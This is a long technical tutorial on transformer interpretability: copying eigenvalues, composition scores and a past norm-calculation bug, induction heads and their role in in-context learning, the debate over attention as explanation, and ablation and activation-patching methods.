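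Factored form also makes eigenvalues cheap. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector that $M$ only stretches, $Mv = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the amount. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two factors. If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is not zero, then

$$BA(Bv) = B(ABv) = \lambda (Bv)$$

so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$. The 50,000 × 50,000 matrix $AB$ therefore has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64 × 64 matrix $BA$, and its other eigenvalues, at least 49,936 of them, are zero.

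### Testing a head for copying

A copying head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the expanded OV circuit to detect such heads without having to read its billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. Eigenvectors usually have entries of both signs, so the combination might contrast singular words with plural words, with each group raising the logits of its own members and lowering those of the other group. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues clearly skewed toward positive values, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they read the largest entries.

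Positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, though. Elhage and colleagues point out that eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, and that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. A case with two tokens is

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token (the first column) lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average over the tokens. Two alternatives are to look at the diagonal directly or to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures also pointed to copying in the one-layer models, but Elhage and colleagues don't regard any of them as a full definition. Some heads in slightly larger models copy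 gender, number or tense from nearby words, which a token-by-token measure would mostly miss.

Some heads that attend mainly to the current token have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$, so they write back roughly the opposite of what they read. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these heads may be clearing space in the residual stream.

### Composition scores

A composition score measures how strongly a later head reads from the directions that an earlier one writes to. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues take the size of the virtual weight relative to its factors:

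$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the ratio for V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ instead of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$. From each ratio they subtract the average for random matrices of the same shapes.

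The ratio can't exceed 1, but good values are much lower. Suppose both matrices use 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream, all with equal strength. If the dimensions are the same, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. If one matrix has a random orientation, it is about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$, and if the dimensions are perpendicular, it is zero. Most pairs of heads in the two-layer model scored well below random matrices, possibly because training reduced the overlap between the dimensions they use. The calculation involves only weights, so a high score doesn't show whether the heads use the connection on real text.

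### The 2021 Frobenius-norm error

The composition diagram in the 2021 paper was wrong because of a mistake in a shortcut. Elhage and colleagues had written a library for long chains of low-rank matrices, which reordered products to make them cheaper. That is valid for eigenvalues, and for the trace (the sum of the diagonal), because $\mathrm{Tr}(AB) = \mathrm{Tr}(BA)$. The library did the same for the Frobenius norm, where it is not valid. Two small matrices show why:

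$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},\quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},\qquad AB = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},\quad BA = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both products have only zero eigenvalues, as the identity requires, but the norm of $AB$ is 0 and the norm of $BA$ is 1. The Frobenius norm depends on singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors and can change when the order of the factors changes. In his correction, Olah suggests that whoever wrote the code may have applied the eigenvalue identity to singular values.

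For K-composition, the researchers meant to compute the norm of $W_Q^{\top} W_K W_O W_V$, with the first two matrices from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. The library instead computed the norm of $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^{\top}$ or of $W_V W_Q^{\top} W_K W_O$. In the second product, $W_K W_O$ measures whether the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote, and $W_V W_Q^{\top}$ measures whether the later head's queries read from the same directions as the earlier head's values. The norm is large only if both hold. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, happen to need both. The faulty score therefore picked out the induction heads very clearly and filtered out most other composition.

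The error affected only one diagram. The corrected version still shows the main connection, in which the induction heads depend on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. It also shows more composition elsewhere, including two induction heads that also use a head attending to the last several tokens. The original diagram made the model look simpler than it was, because all the significant composition in it involved a single first-layer head.

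A correct shortcut takes just as little compute. Because $\lVert AB\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(A^{\top}A\,BB^{\top})$, the norm requires only two 64 × 64 matrices, $A^{\top}A$ and $BB^{\top}$. Comparing any such shortcut with the full product on a few small random matrices takes seconds and would have exposed the 2021 error.

### Drawing the contractions

Graphical tensor notation, which Roger Penrose introduced in 1971, represents a tensor as a shape with one line, or leg, for each index, so a vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means contracting over their shared index, and a line with no shape on it represents an identity matrix. Taylor applied the notation to transformer circuits.

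In a diagram of an attention head with a frozen pattern, the stream $x$ is a circle with two legs, one for position and one for the stream coordinate. The position leg connects to a circle for $A$, whose other leg runs off the page as the destination position. The coordinate leg connects to $W_V$, and a thin leg of size 64 connects $W_V$ to $W_O$, whose last leg runs off the page as the new stream coordinate. The two chains meet only at $x$, so the diagram shows that where a head moves information is separate from what it moves. It also shows the 64-dimensional bottleneck.

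An einsum string contains the same information as a diagram, but a reader has to match up the letters. Taylor gives an example with ten tensors and thirteen indices whose formula and code are both tedious to parse. In the diagram, no leg is left unconnected, so the result must be a single number. Diagrams also make some identities obvious. The trace of $AB$ is a closed loop, and sliding $A$ around the loop to the other side of $B$ changes nothing, so $\mathrm{tr}(AB) = \mathrm{tr}(BA)$.

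The notation comes from quantum physics, where all the operations are linear. For neural networks, Taylor adds bubbles around the nonlinear steps, and everything inside a bubble has to be contracted before the function is applied. The attention pattern needs a bubble containing two copies of $x$ joined through $W_Q$ and $W_K$. In a second attention layer, the queries, keys and values can each read either the original input or the first layer's output, which makes eight combinations. With the direct path and the first layer's own output, Taylor counts ten terms in the expansion, but he warns that the sum isn't strictly valid as drawn, because the softmax doesn't act on each term separately.

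Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, ties the drawings more closely to code by labeling the legs with the letters of a PyTorch einsum string, so one can copy the string off the diagram. Taylor used the notation to analyze trained models, whereas Barbiero uses it to design models that are meant to be interpretable from the start. His main example is the language model Steerling-8B, which he reduces to one diagram and 33 lines of code by leaving out batches and showing a single attention head. The diagrams match the code exactly only for the multilinear steps. Nonlinear functions, masking and top-k selection need ad hoc symbols, and Barbiero concedes that diagrams of full architectures quickly become unwieldy. For circuit analysis, the diagrams are probably most useful for a few heads at a time.

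### Libraries

Copying tests and composition scores need only the weights, so plain PyTorch or NumPy is enough. Direct logit attribution also needs the activations from a particular run, and interventions need a way to change them mid-run.

Elhage and colleagues used Garcon, an in-house Anthropic library that gives access to the weights and activations of models of any size. They also used it to build an internal website where researchers could edit a text and watch the attention patterns change. Outside Anthropic, researchers often use TransformerLens for small and medium open models. It attaches hooks to a model's internal steps so that a researcher can read or replace the values there. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presents circuitry, a package that wraps TransformerLens so that users don't have to handle individual hooks. The nnsight library works on a model's existing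 PyTorch code, which makes it convenient for architectures that TransformerLens doesn't support.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took a different approach with rust_circuit, which represents a model as an expression of tensor operations that a researcher can rewrite step by step. This suits path expansion well, but newcomers may struggle to get started because PyPI, the Python package index, lists a package of that name without a project description. Tensorgrad computes derivatives of tensor diagrams symbolically and can handle general functions as well as contractions. Its developer describes it in a comment under *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, the forum version of Taylor's paper.

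### Usual errors

The most common mistake in direct logit attribution is leaving out the normalisation scale. Suppose a head's output, contracted with the "Mary" minus "John" direction, gives 30, and the standard deviation of the final stream vector is 20. The head then contributes 30/20 = 1.5 to the logit gap. The scale has to come from the complete stream, because dividing each head's output by its own standard deviation would make weak heads look as important as strong ones. Omitting the scale distorts comparisons between prompts, though it does not change the ranking of heads on one prompt.

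Analyses based on weight products can omit biases. A model with biases is equivalent to one without them that has an extra input coordinate fixed at 1, and libraries may fold biases into neighbouring weights when they load a model. A bias on the values adds the same vector at every position, whatever the head attends to, because the attention weights sum to one. Assuming no rotary embeddings, a bias on the keys cancels in the softmax. A bias on the queries favours some source tokens over others, and $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ alone doesn't include this effect. To check for missing terms, one can add up the contributions of the embedding, heads, MLP layers and biases and compare the total with the model's actual logit.

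With rotary embeddings, the QK product $W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i} W_K$ includes a rotation that depends on the distance between tokens. A query or key composition score therefore holds for only one distance, and leaving out $R$ gives the score for a token attending to itself. Rotary embeddings don't affect the OV circuit.

Many newer models also share one set of keys and values between several query heads. The single letter `h` no longer works for these models, so the scores need one letter for the group and another for the head within it, as in `'gsie,gje->gsij'`. Each head still has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, but all heads in a group share $W_K$ and $W_V$. If four heads in a group show strong V-composition with the same earlier head, that is weaker evidence than four independent results, because all four use the same $W_V$.

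## Reading annotated attention plots: the induction head

An attention pattern has one weight for each pair of tokens, which is too many to read as a list of numbers, so researchers plot them. In a heat map, each row stands for a token that attends (the destination) and each column for a token it attends to (the source). Darker cells mean larger weights, and the half above the diagonal is empty because tokens can't attend to later ones. Another common plot shows the text itself. When the reader points at a token, the earlier tokens are coloured by how much attention that token gives them.

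Both displays show where a head attends, but a head can attend strongly to a token and move almost no information from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore added other quantities to their plots and used these plots to work out how induction heads continue repeated text.

### What each annotation shows and hides

Suppose a text mentions the Dursleys from *Harry Potter* twice, and the tokenizer splits "The Dursleys" into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". At the second "D", one row of a head's pattern might look like this (the numbers are invented):

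| Source | Attention weight | Norm of value vector | Weight × norm | Effect on the logit of "urs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.0 |
| "urs" | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | +1.8 |
| "proud" | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | −0.1 |

The attention weights in a row must add up to one, so a head that finds no match must still put its attention somewhere. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position, and that the value vectors there are small. The start token has the largest raw attention weights, but these may overstate its importance.

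Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the norm (length) of the source's value vector, $A_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$. This measures the size of the vector the head moves from each position. In the example, the start token's share falls from 60% to 7%, while the share of "urs" rises from 30% to 70%. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had already proposed a similar measure, which takes the norm after the output matrix as well. The two can differ because $W_O$ may shrink one value vector more than another of the same length. Neither measure includes direction, so two sources that supply equally long vectors in opposite directions look like strong contributions even though they cancel out.

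The logit effect is the head's direct logit attribution for the token that comes next in the text, $(W_U W_O^h r^h)_{\text{next}}$. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) splits this number by source, as in the last column of the table. It also subtracts the mean from the head's contributions to all the logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the vector from "proud" is a third as long as the one from "urs", but it barely changes the logit of "urs".

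The logit effect leaves out any effect a head has through later layers. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps translate between English, French and German. It didn't always raise the logit of the right translation, even when it attended to the matching word, and they guess that later layers process its output further. The logit effect also covers only the token that actually comes next in the text. If a head strongly raises the logit of "D" after "Mrs" but the next word is "Potter", the mistake is hard to see in the plot.

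The interactive plots take some care to read because the two colours refer to different rows of the attention pattern. For a selected token, red marks where the head attends from that token, which affects the prediction of the next token. Blue marks the earlier tokens that helped predict the selected token itself, so it refers to the previous token's row.

Key and query intensity explain the attention score instead of the output. They measure how much each token in the text raises the score between a given destination and source. One can compute them from the path expansion of the scores. Let $s_{ab}$ be the part of the score that comes from token $a$ on the query side and token $b$ on the key side, added up over all types of term. Then

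$$\text{query intensity of } a = \sum_b s_{ab}, \qquad \text{key intensity of } b = \sum_a s_{ab}$$

The key intensity can fall on a different token from the one the head attends to. This happens when an earlier head has copied information between positions, which none of the other annotations shows. Like the expansion, these intensities are computed with the earlier attention patterns held fixed, so they don't explain why the earlier head attended where it did.

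Several libraries draw such plots. Anthropic made the plots in the 2022 paper with PySvelte, a library it released for calling interactive displays from Python. Its attention display shows a small heat map for each head next to text that responds to the cursor. CircuitsVis, a later open-source library in the same style, draws attention patterns and coloured text from any arrays the user passes in, so it can also show value-weighted patterns. BertViz draws raw attention as lines between two copies of the text. It also has an overview of every head in every layer, and a view that shows how each coordinate contributes to the match between a query and a key. For circuit analysis, being able to plot one's own quantities probably matters more than the style of the display, because raw weights alone can be misleading.

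### From stripes to a hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Using composition scores, they had identified one first-layer head and several second-layer heads that read its output (the corrected diagram adds a few more connections). They plotted the value-weighted patterns of these heads on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*.

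The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two back. On a heat map, this appears as a line just below the diagonal, whatever the text. The second-layer heads produce short stripes further from the diagonal where text repeats. If a phrase starts at position $p$ and again $d$ tokens later, then the $k$th token of the second copy attends to the token after the $k$th token of the first. The corresponding cells form a line parallel to the diagonal and $d-1$ places below it. Pointing at the pieces of "Dursley" and "Potters" in the text also shows the heads attending to earlier instances of the token that comes next.

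The hypothesis is that these heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If there is none, they attend to the start token and do nothing.

One paragraph can't establish this, because a one-layer model also copies tokens to places where they could plausibly come next. A head in such a model might attend from "D" to "urs" because "urs" often follows "D" in its training data. The opening of *Harry Potter* is also so well known that it may appear many times in the model's training data.

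Elhage and colleagues therefore gave the model a sequence of random tokens from its vocabulary, repeated three times. The model cannot use statistics from training to predict which random token follows another. For a sequence of $L$ tokens, the hypothesis predicts no stripes in the first copy, a stripe $L-1$ places below the diagonal in the second, and possibly another at $2L-1$ in the third. The heads followed the repeats even though the text was unlike anything in training, and the researchers took this as fairly strong evidence for the hypothesis.

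Olsson and colleagues later turned the test into a number, the prefix-matching score. They repeat 25 random tokens four times and measure the average share of attention a head gives to the tokens right after earlier copies of the current one. A separate copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Researchers can use these scores to search a model with thousands of heads without looking at any plots, but researchers who rely on them may miss what a head does on ordinary text.

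### Tracing the match to the first layer

A head computes its score from the vectors at the destination and the source. At the second "D", the head has to recognise "urs" as the right source, yet nothing in the embedding of "urs" records that "D" came before it. The previous-token head supplies this information:

1. In the first layer, at the first "urs", the previous-token head attends to "D" and writes a copy of it into the stream, in different directions from the token's own embedding.
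2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at "urs" from those directions, so the key represents "D".
3. At the second "D", the head's query also represents "D". The query matches the key, and the head attends to "urs".
4. The OV circuit copies "urs" to the current position and raises its logit.

Steps 1 and 2 are K-composition. If the first head attended only to the previous token, the K-composition term in the score between destination $i$ and source $j$ would be $t_i^{\top} W\, t_{j-1}$, where $W$ is the product of the weights along that path. If $W$ is a matching matrix, one that gives identical tokens a high score, this term is large when the destination token matches the token before the source. In this example, the key intensity falls on the first "D" and the attention falls on "urs".

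If this explanation is right, both $W$ and the expanded OV circuit should have mainly positive eigenvalues, $W$ because it matches tokens and the OV circuit because it copies them. When Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are positive. They had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, so they considered whether the check was circular. But a composition score measures only size. Reversing the sign of the previous-token head's values would leave the score unchanged and make every positive eigenvalue of $W$ negative. The faulty score in the original diagram would also be unchanged, so the argument still holds after the correction.

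Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group found the same two kinds of head in its own two-layer models, replaced their attention scores with idealised versions, and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing each head this avoided. For the first-layer head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attention to the start token and to exact matches avoided about 65%. Matching two tokens, so that "A B C … A B" leads to C, avoided another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's benefit unexplained.

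Softer matching may account for part of the gap. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can blend several predictions when its attention isn't all-or-nothing. With very large attention weights, the circuit counts what followed exact matches of the last $k$ tokens. With smaller ones, it also draws on shorter matches and on tokens with no match, much as older language models smoothed their word counts. The proof covers what the architecture can do and doesn't establish whether trained heads do the same.

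Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a second mechanism instead of shifting keys. GPT-2 keeps position information in the residual stream, so an earlier head can attend to the previous occurrence of the current token and copy its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to move that position one step forward and attends there. This would produce the same stripes, so a reader can't tell the two mechanisms apart from an attention plot of the induction head alone.

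### Checking the virtual heads

So far, we have described the second-layer heads as reading a key and copying a token. They could also form virtual heads with the first-layer heads. If each layer has 12 heads, there are 144 such pairs, and their combined effect could matter even if each one is weak. The repeated runs with frozen patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call term-importance analysis, test all the pairs at once.

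With the patterns frozen, let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the linear maps for the two layers, each summed over its heads, and let $x$ be the embedded text. After the first run, which records the patterns, each layer adds what it saved in the run before:

| Run | Added by layer 1 | Added by layer 2 | Final stream | Saved from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing | nothing | $x$ | $H_2x$ |
| 3 | $H_1x$ | $H_2x$ | $x + H_1x + H_2x$ | $H_2x + H_2H_1x$ |
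| 4 | $H_1x$ | $H_2x + H_2H_1x$ | $x + H_1x + H_2x + H_2H_1x$ | the same |

The only difference between the last two runs is $H_2H_1x$, the sum of all the virtual heads. Because the loss barely fell between them, an explanation of this model can leave out virtual heads. It must still include the previous-token head, whose influence is already in the saved attention patterns.

### The larger claim about in-context learning

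A two-layer model without MLPs is a toy model, so Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads also explain most in-context learning in large models, meaning their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They trained or reused 34 models, including models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th.

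All the models with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training. In the full-scale models, this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss between early and late tokens in the text rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, as a geometric average). Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, didn't develop heads with high prefix-matching scores, and their difference in loss didn't rise abruptly.

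The changes in individual predictions fit the hypothesis. In the *Harry Potter* passage, the models became much better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

But two things that appear together may have a common cause. Training may reach a point where heads in different layers start to work together, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues raise this objection themselves and tried to address it with two experiments. In the first, they gave each head a trainable number $\alpha$ that mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

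$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. These "smeared keys" do the job of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than they did without them.

In the second experiment, they removed one head at a time from the small models, making more than 50,000 removals, counting repeats at different stages of training. Almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. The score is a difference, so it can rise when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction and the earlier text has more left to contribute. The main results come from removals with frozen attention patterns, so these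 results understate the importance of previous-token heads, for the same reason that the term-importance analysis does.

The researchers graded their six arguments by the strength and type of the evidence:

| Argument | Type of evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift both | Interventional | Medium | Weak |
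| Removing induction heads lowers the score | Causal | Strong, but medium for "most" in models with MLPs | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | Examples | Not used | Plausible |
| The known mechanism should improve prediction | Mechanistic | Strong for "some", weak at best for "most" | Medium for "some" |
| Large models resemble small ones on every measure | Analogy | Not used | Analogy only |

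The examples of abstract tasks came from the 13-billion-parameter model. One task used lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From each colon, one head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category. This head also had a prefix-matching score of 0.94 on random tokens, so it qualified as an ordinary induction head. The translation head qualified too, though its copying score was only 0.20.

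For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational. The measure of in-context learning is also open to doubt, because a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model scored about the same after the sudden change. One would expect the larger model to be better at learning a new task from examples in the prompt.

### Function-vector heads and later evidence

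Most people now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, or learning from examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose average output on few-shot prompts represents the task. The sum of these outputs is called a function vector. Inserting the vector for antonyms into a prompt with no examples can make the model produce antonyms. On few-shot prompts, the strongest of these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might. But several of them don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, so readers can't distinguish the two types from a plot of the few-shot prompt alone.

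In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored heads for induction on repeated random tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since in most models the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

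This correlation can distort an ablation, because removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When removing one type, Yin and Steinhardt therefore left the top 2% of the other type in place. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. On the loss difference that Olsson's group used, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with size. The two studies measured different abilities, so they disagree less than they seem to.

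The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score already measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, whereas the induction score measures an attention pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt tested the heads on 19 other tasks, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a function-vector head is at the 92nd percentile for induction, part of its effect may still come from induction.

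Training snapshots suggest that induction heads can develop into function-vector heads. Across seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt favour the view that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as other uses are added. Distinguishing these explanations would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

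*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports a division of labour between induction heads and function-vector heads. It repeated the ablations on a standard model, a model that gains layers during training and a model that runs the same layers several times. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one, so how much a model relies on each type of head depends on its architecture as well as its size.

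Induction heads seem most important where order matters. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studied how models tend to favour whatever came right after the earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing heads with high induction scores substantially reduced this tendency. It also impaired the models' ability to recall lists in order more than removing random heads did.

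Even plain copying depends on more than the induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from small open models, and then the MLP block in the same layer. The MLP mattered as much or more. In Pythia-70M, removing it lowered a copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. Across eight models, a higher induction score went with more in-context learning, but the correlation was not statistically significant. A strong stripe in an attention plot is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that head.

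Function-vector heads are also a mixed group. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some candidate heads in three Pythia models oppose the correct answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) showed that in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, a function vector specifies a rule, but the model usually needs other heads to turn that rule into an answer. The task was to continue patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. With no examples, accuracy was 1%, and inserting a function vector raised it to 86%. When the experimenters also removed nine later heads that retrieve the actual token, accuracy fell to 13%.

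### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were asking whether attention weights explain a prediction before they studied transformer circuits. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models with an attention layer on a range of language tasks and found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. They could also shuffle the weights, or search for a very different set, and get nearly the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) illustrates this with a text in which John and then Sandra travel to the garden. The model attends to the second "garden", where Sandra went. If other weights give the same answer, the first set can't be its only explanation.

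Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights inside trained text classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Higher weights tended to go with larger effects, but rankings that used gradients predicted the effects better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must involve the whole model. One of their four proposed tests replaces the learned weights with uniform ones. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), this made little difference on some datasets, so attention wasn't needed there, and rearranging it could hardly have changed the predictions. Another test transfers the weights to a simpler network.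 The learned weights improved that network, while the adversarial ones did poorly, which suggests that the learned weights contain real information about the words. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still relies on a related defence, that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim, since many incompatible explanations could meet the same standard.

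Value-weighting accounts for some of these results. If two positions both have tiny value vectors, a head can shift all its attention from one to the other while barely changing its output. The two patterns look completely different on a raw plot, but a value-weighted plot shows almost nothing in either case.

The models in this dispute were mostly recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism. Elhage and colleagues give a more specific answer for attention-only transformers. When a head acts alone, its attention pattern can be taken literally, and the OV circuit gives its effect on the logits. The pattern becomes misleading when heads compose, because the later head's attention or output depends on what an earlier head moved.

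Induction heads illustrate both cases. For many tokens, it is correct and informative to say that the model predicted "urs" because a head attended to an earlier "urs". But the plot doesn't show why the head attended there. And someone who looked only at the previous-token head would see it attend one token back everywhere, and couldn't tell that the induction heads depend on it.

Gradients don't necessarily do better here. The slope of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 at $A = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $A = 0.99$. As an induction head's attention weight on "urs" approaches 1, a small change in the key therefore has less effect on it. A gradient-based measure would then assign little importance to the first "D", even though that token determined where the head attends.

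## Testing a circuit of attention heads by intervention

An attention plot shows what a head does during a run, but the model's answer may not depend on that head. Another head may do the same job, or what the head wrote may go unused by later layers. To test whether a head matters, researchers change activations partway through a run and measure the effect on the output. Term-importance analysis did this for all the virtual heads at once, and other methods target particular heads or connections. The best-known case is the circuit Wang and colleagues found for the sentences about Mary and John. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

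### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output, commonly in one of three ways, while the prompt and everything earlier in the model stay the same. Later layers recompute using the replaced output, so the result includes all the component's indirect effects.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model was using something the head wrote, but this could be anything, including a constant that later layers use as a bias. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

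Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the model has to detect. A drop in performance after mean ablation supports the narrower claim that the model needed information that varies across the reference sentences.

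Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on one other prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this has the advantage of always using a value the model actually produces. A drop in performance shows that the model needed whatever differs between the two prompts.

### Activation patching, with numbers

Activation patching is resampling with a carefully chosen pair of prompts. The model runs once on each prompt, then again on the second prompt with an activation from the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the original was necessary for the behaviour.

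Let the clean prompt be the usual sentence, which ends "John gave a drink to", and let the corrupted prompt end "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. When the corrupted run receives one head's clean output, the difference rises to 2.1 (all three numbers are invented). Then

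$$\text{fraction restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.1-(-3.5)}{3.5-(-3.5)} = 0.8$$

The head's output is enough to restore 80% of the difference between these two prompts. The result doesn't cover what the prompts share, such as the need for a name after "to". Earlier heads may matter too, because the head's clean output depends on theirs.

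Patching in the two directions, restoring and corrupting, can give different results. If a later component needs both head A and head B, restoring only one does not recover the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it. If one of them is enough, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, and corrupting only one has no effect. Patching one head at a time in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit.

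### Path patching and attribution patching

Patching a head's output affects every later component that reads it. Path patching restricts the change to one connection, from a sender head to a receiver such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record what the receiver would compute.
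3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

If the logit difference drops, the sender affects the receiver without going through another head. MLP layers are not frozen, so the "edge" between the two heads includes any paths through them.

Patching every connection separately is slow. If one counts the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its embedding, heads, MLP layers and logits. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from a gradient:

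$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{orig}})\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is an activation and $m$ is the measure of the output. Computing the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). It doesn't involve changing any activation, so a large estimate only marks a connection as worth testing.

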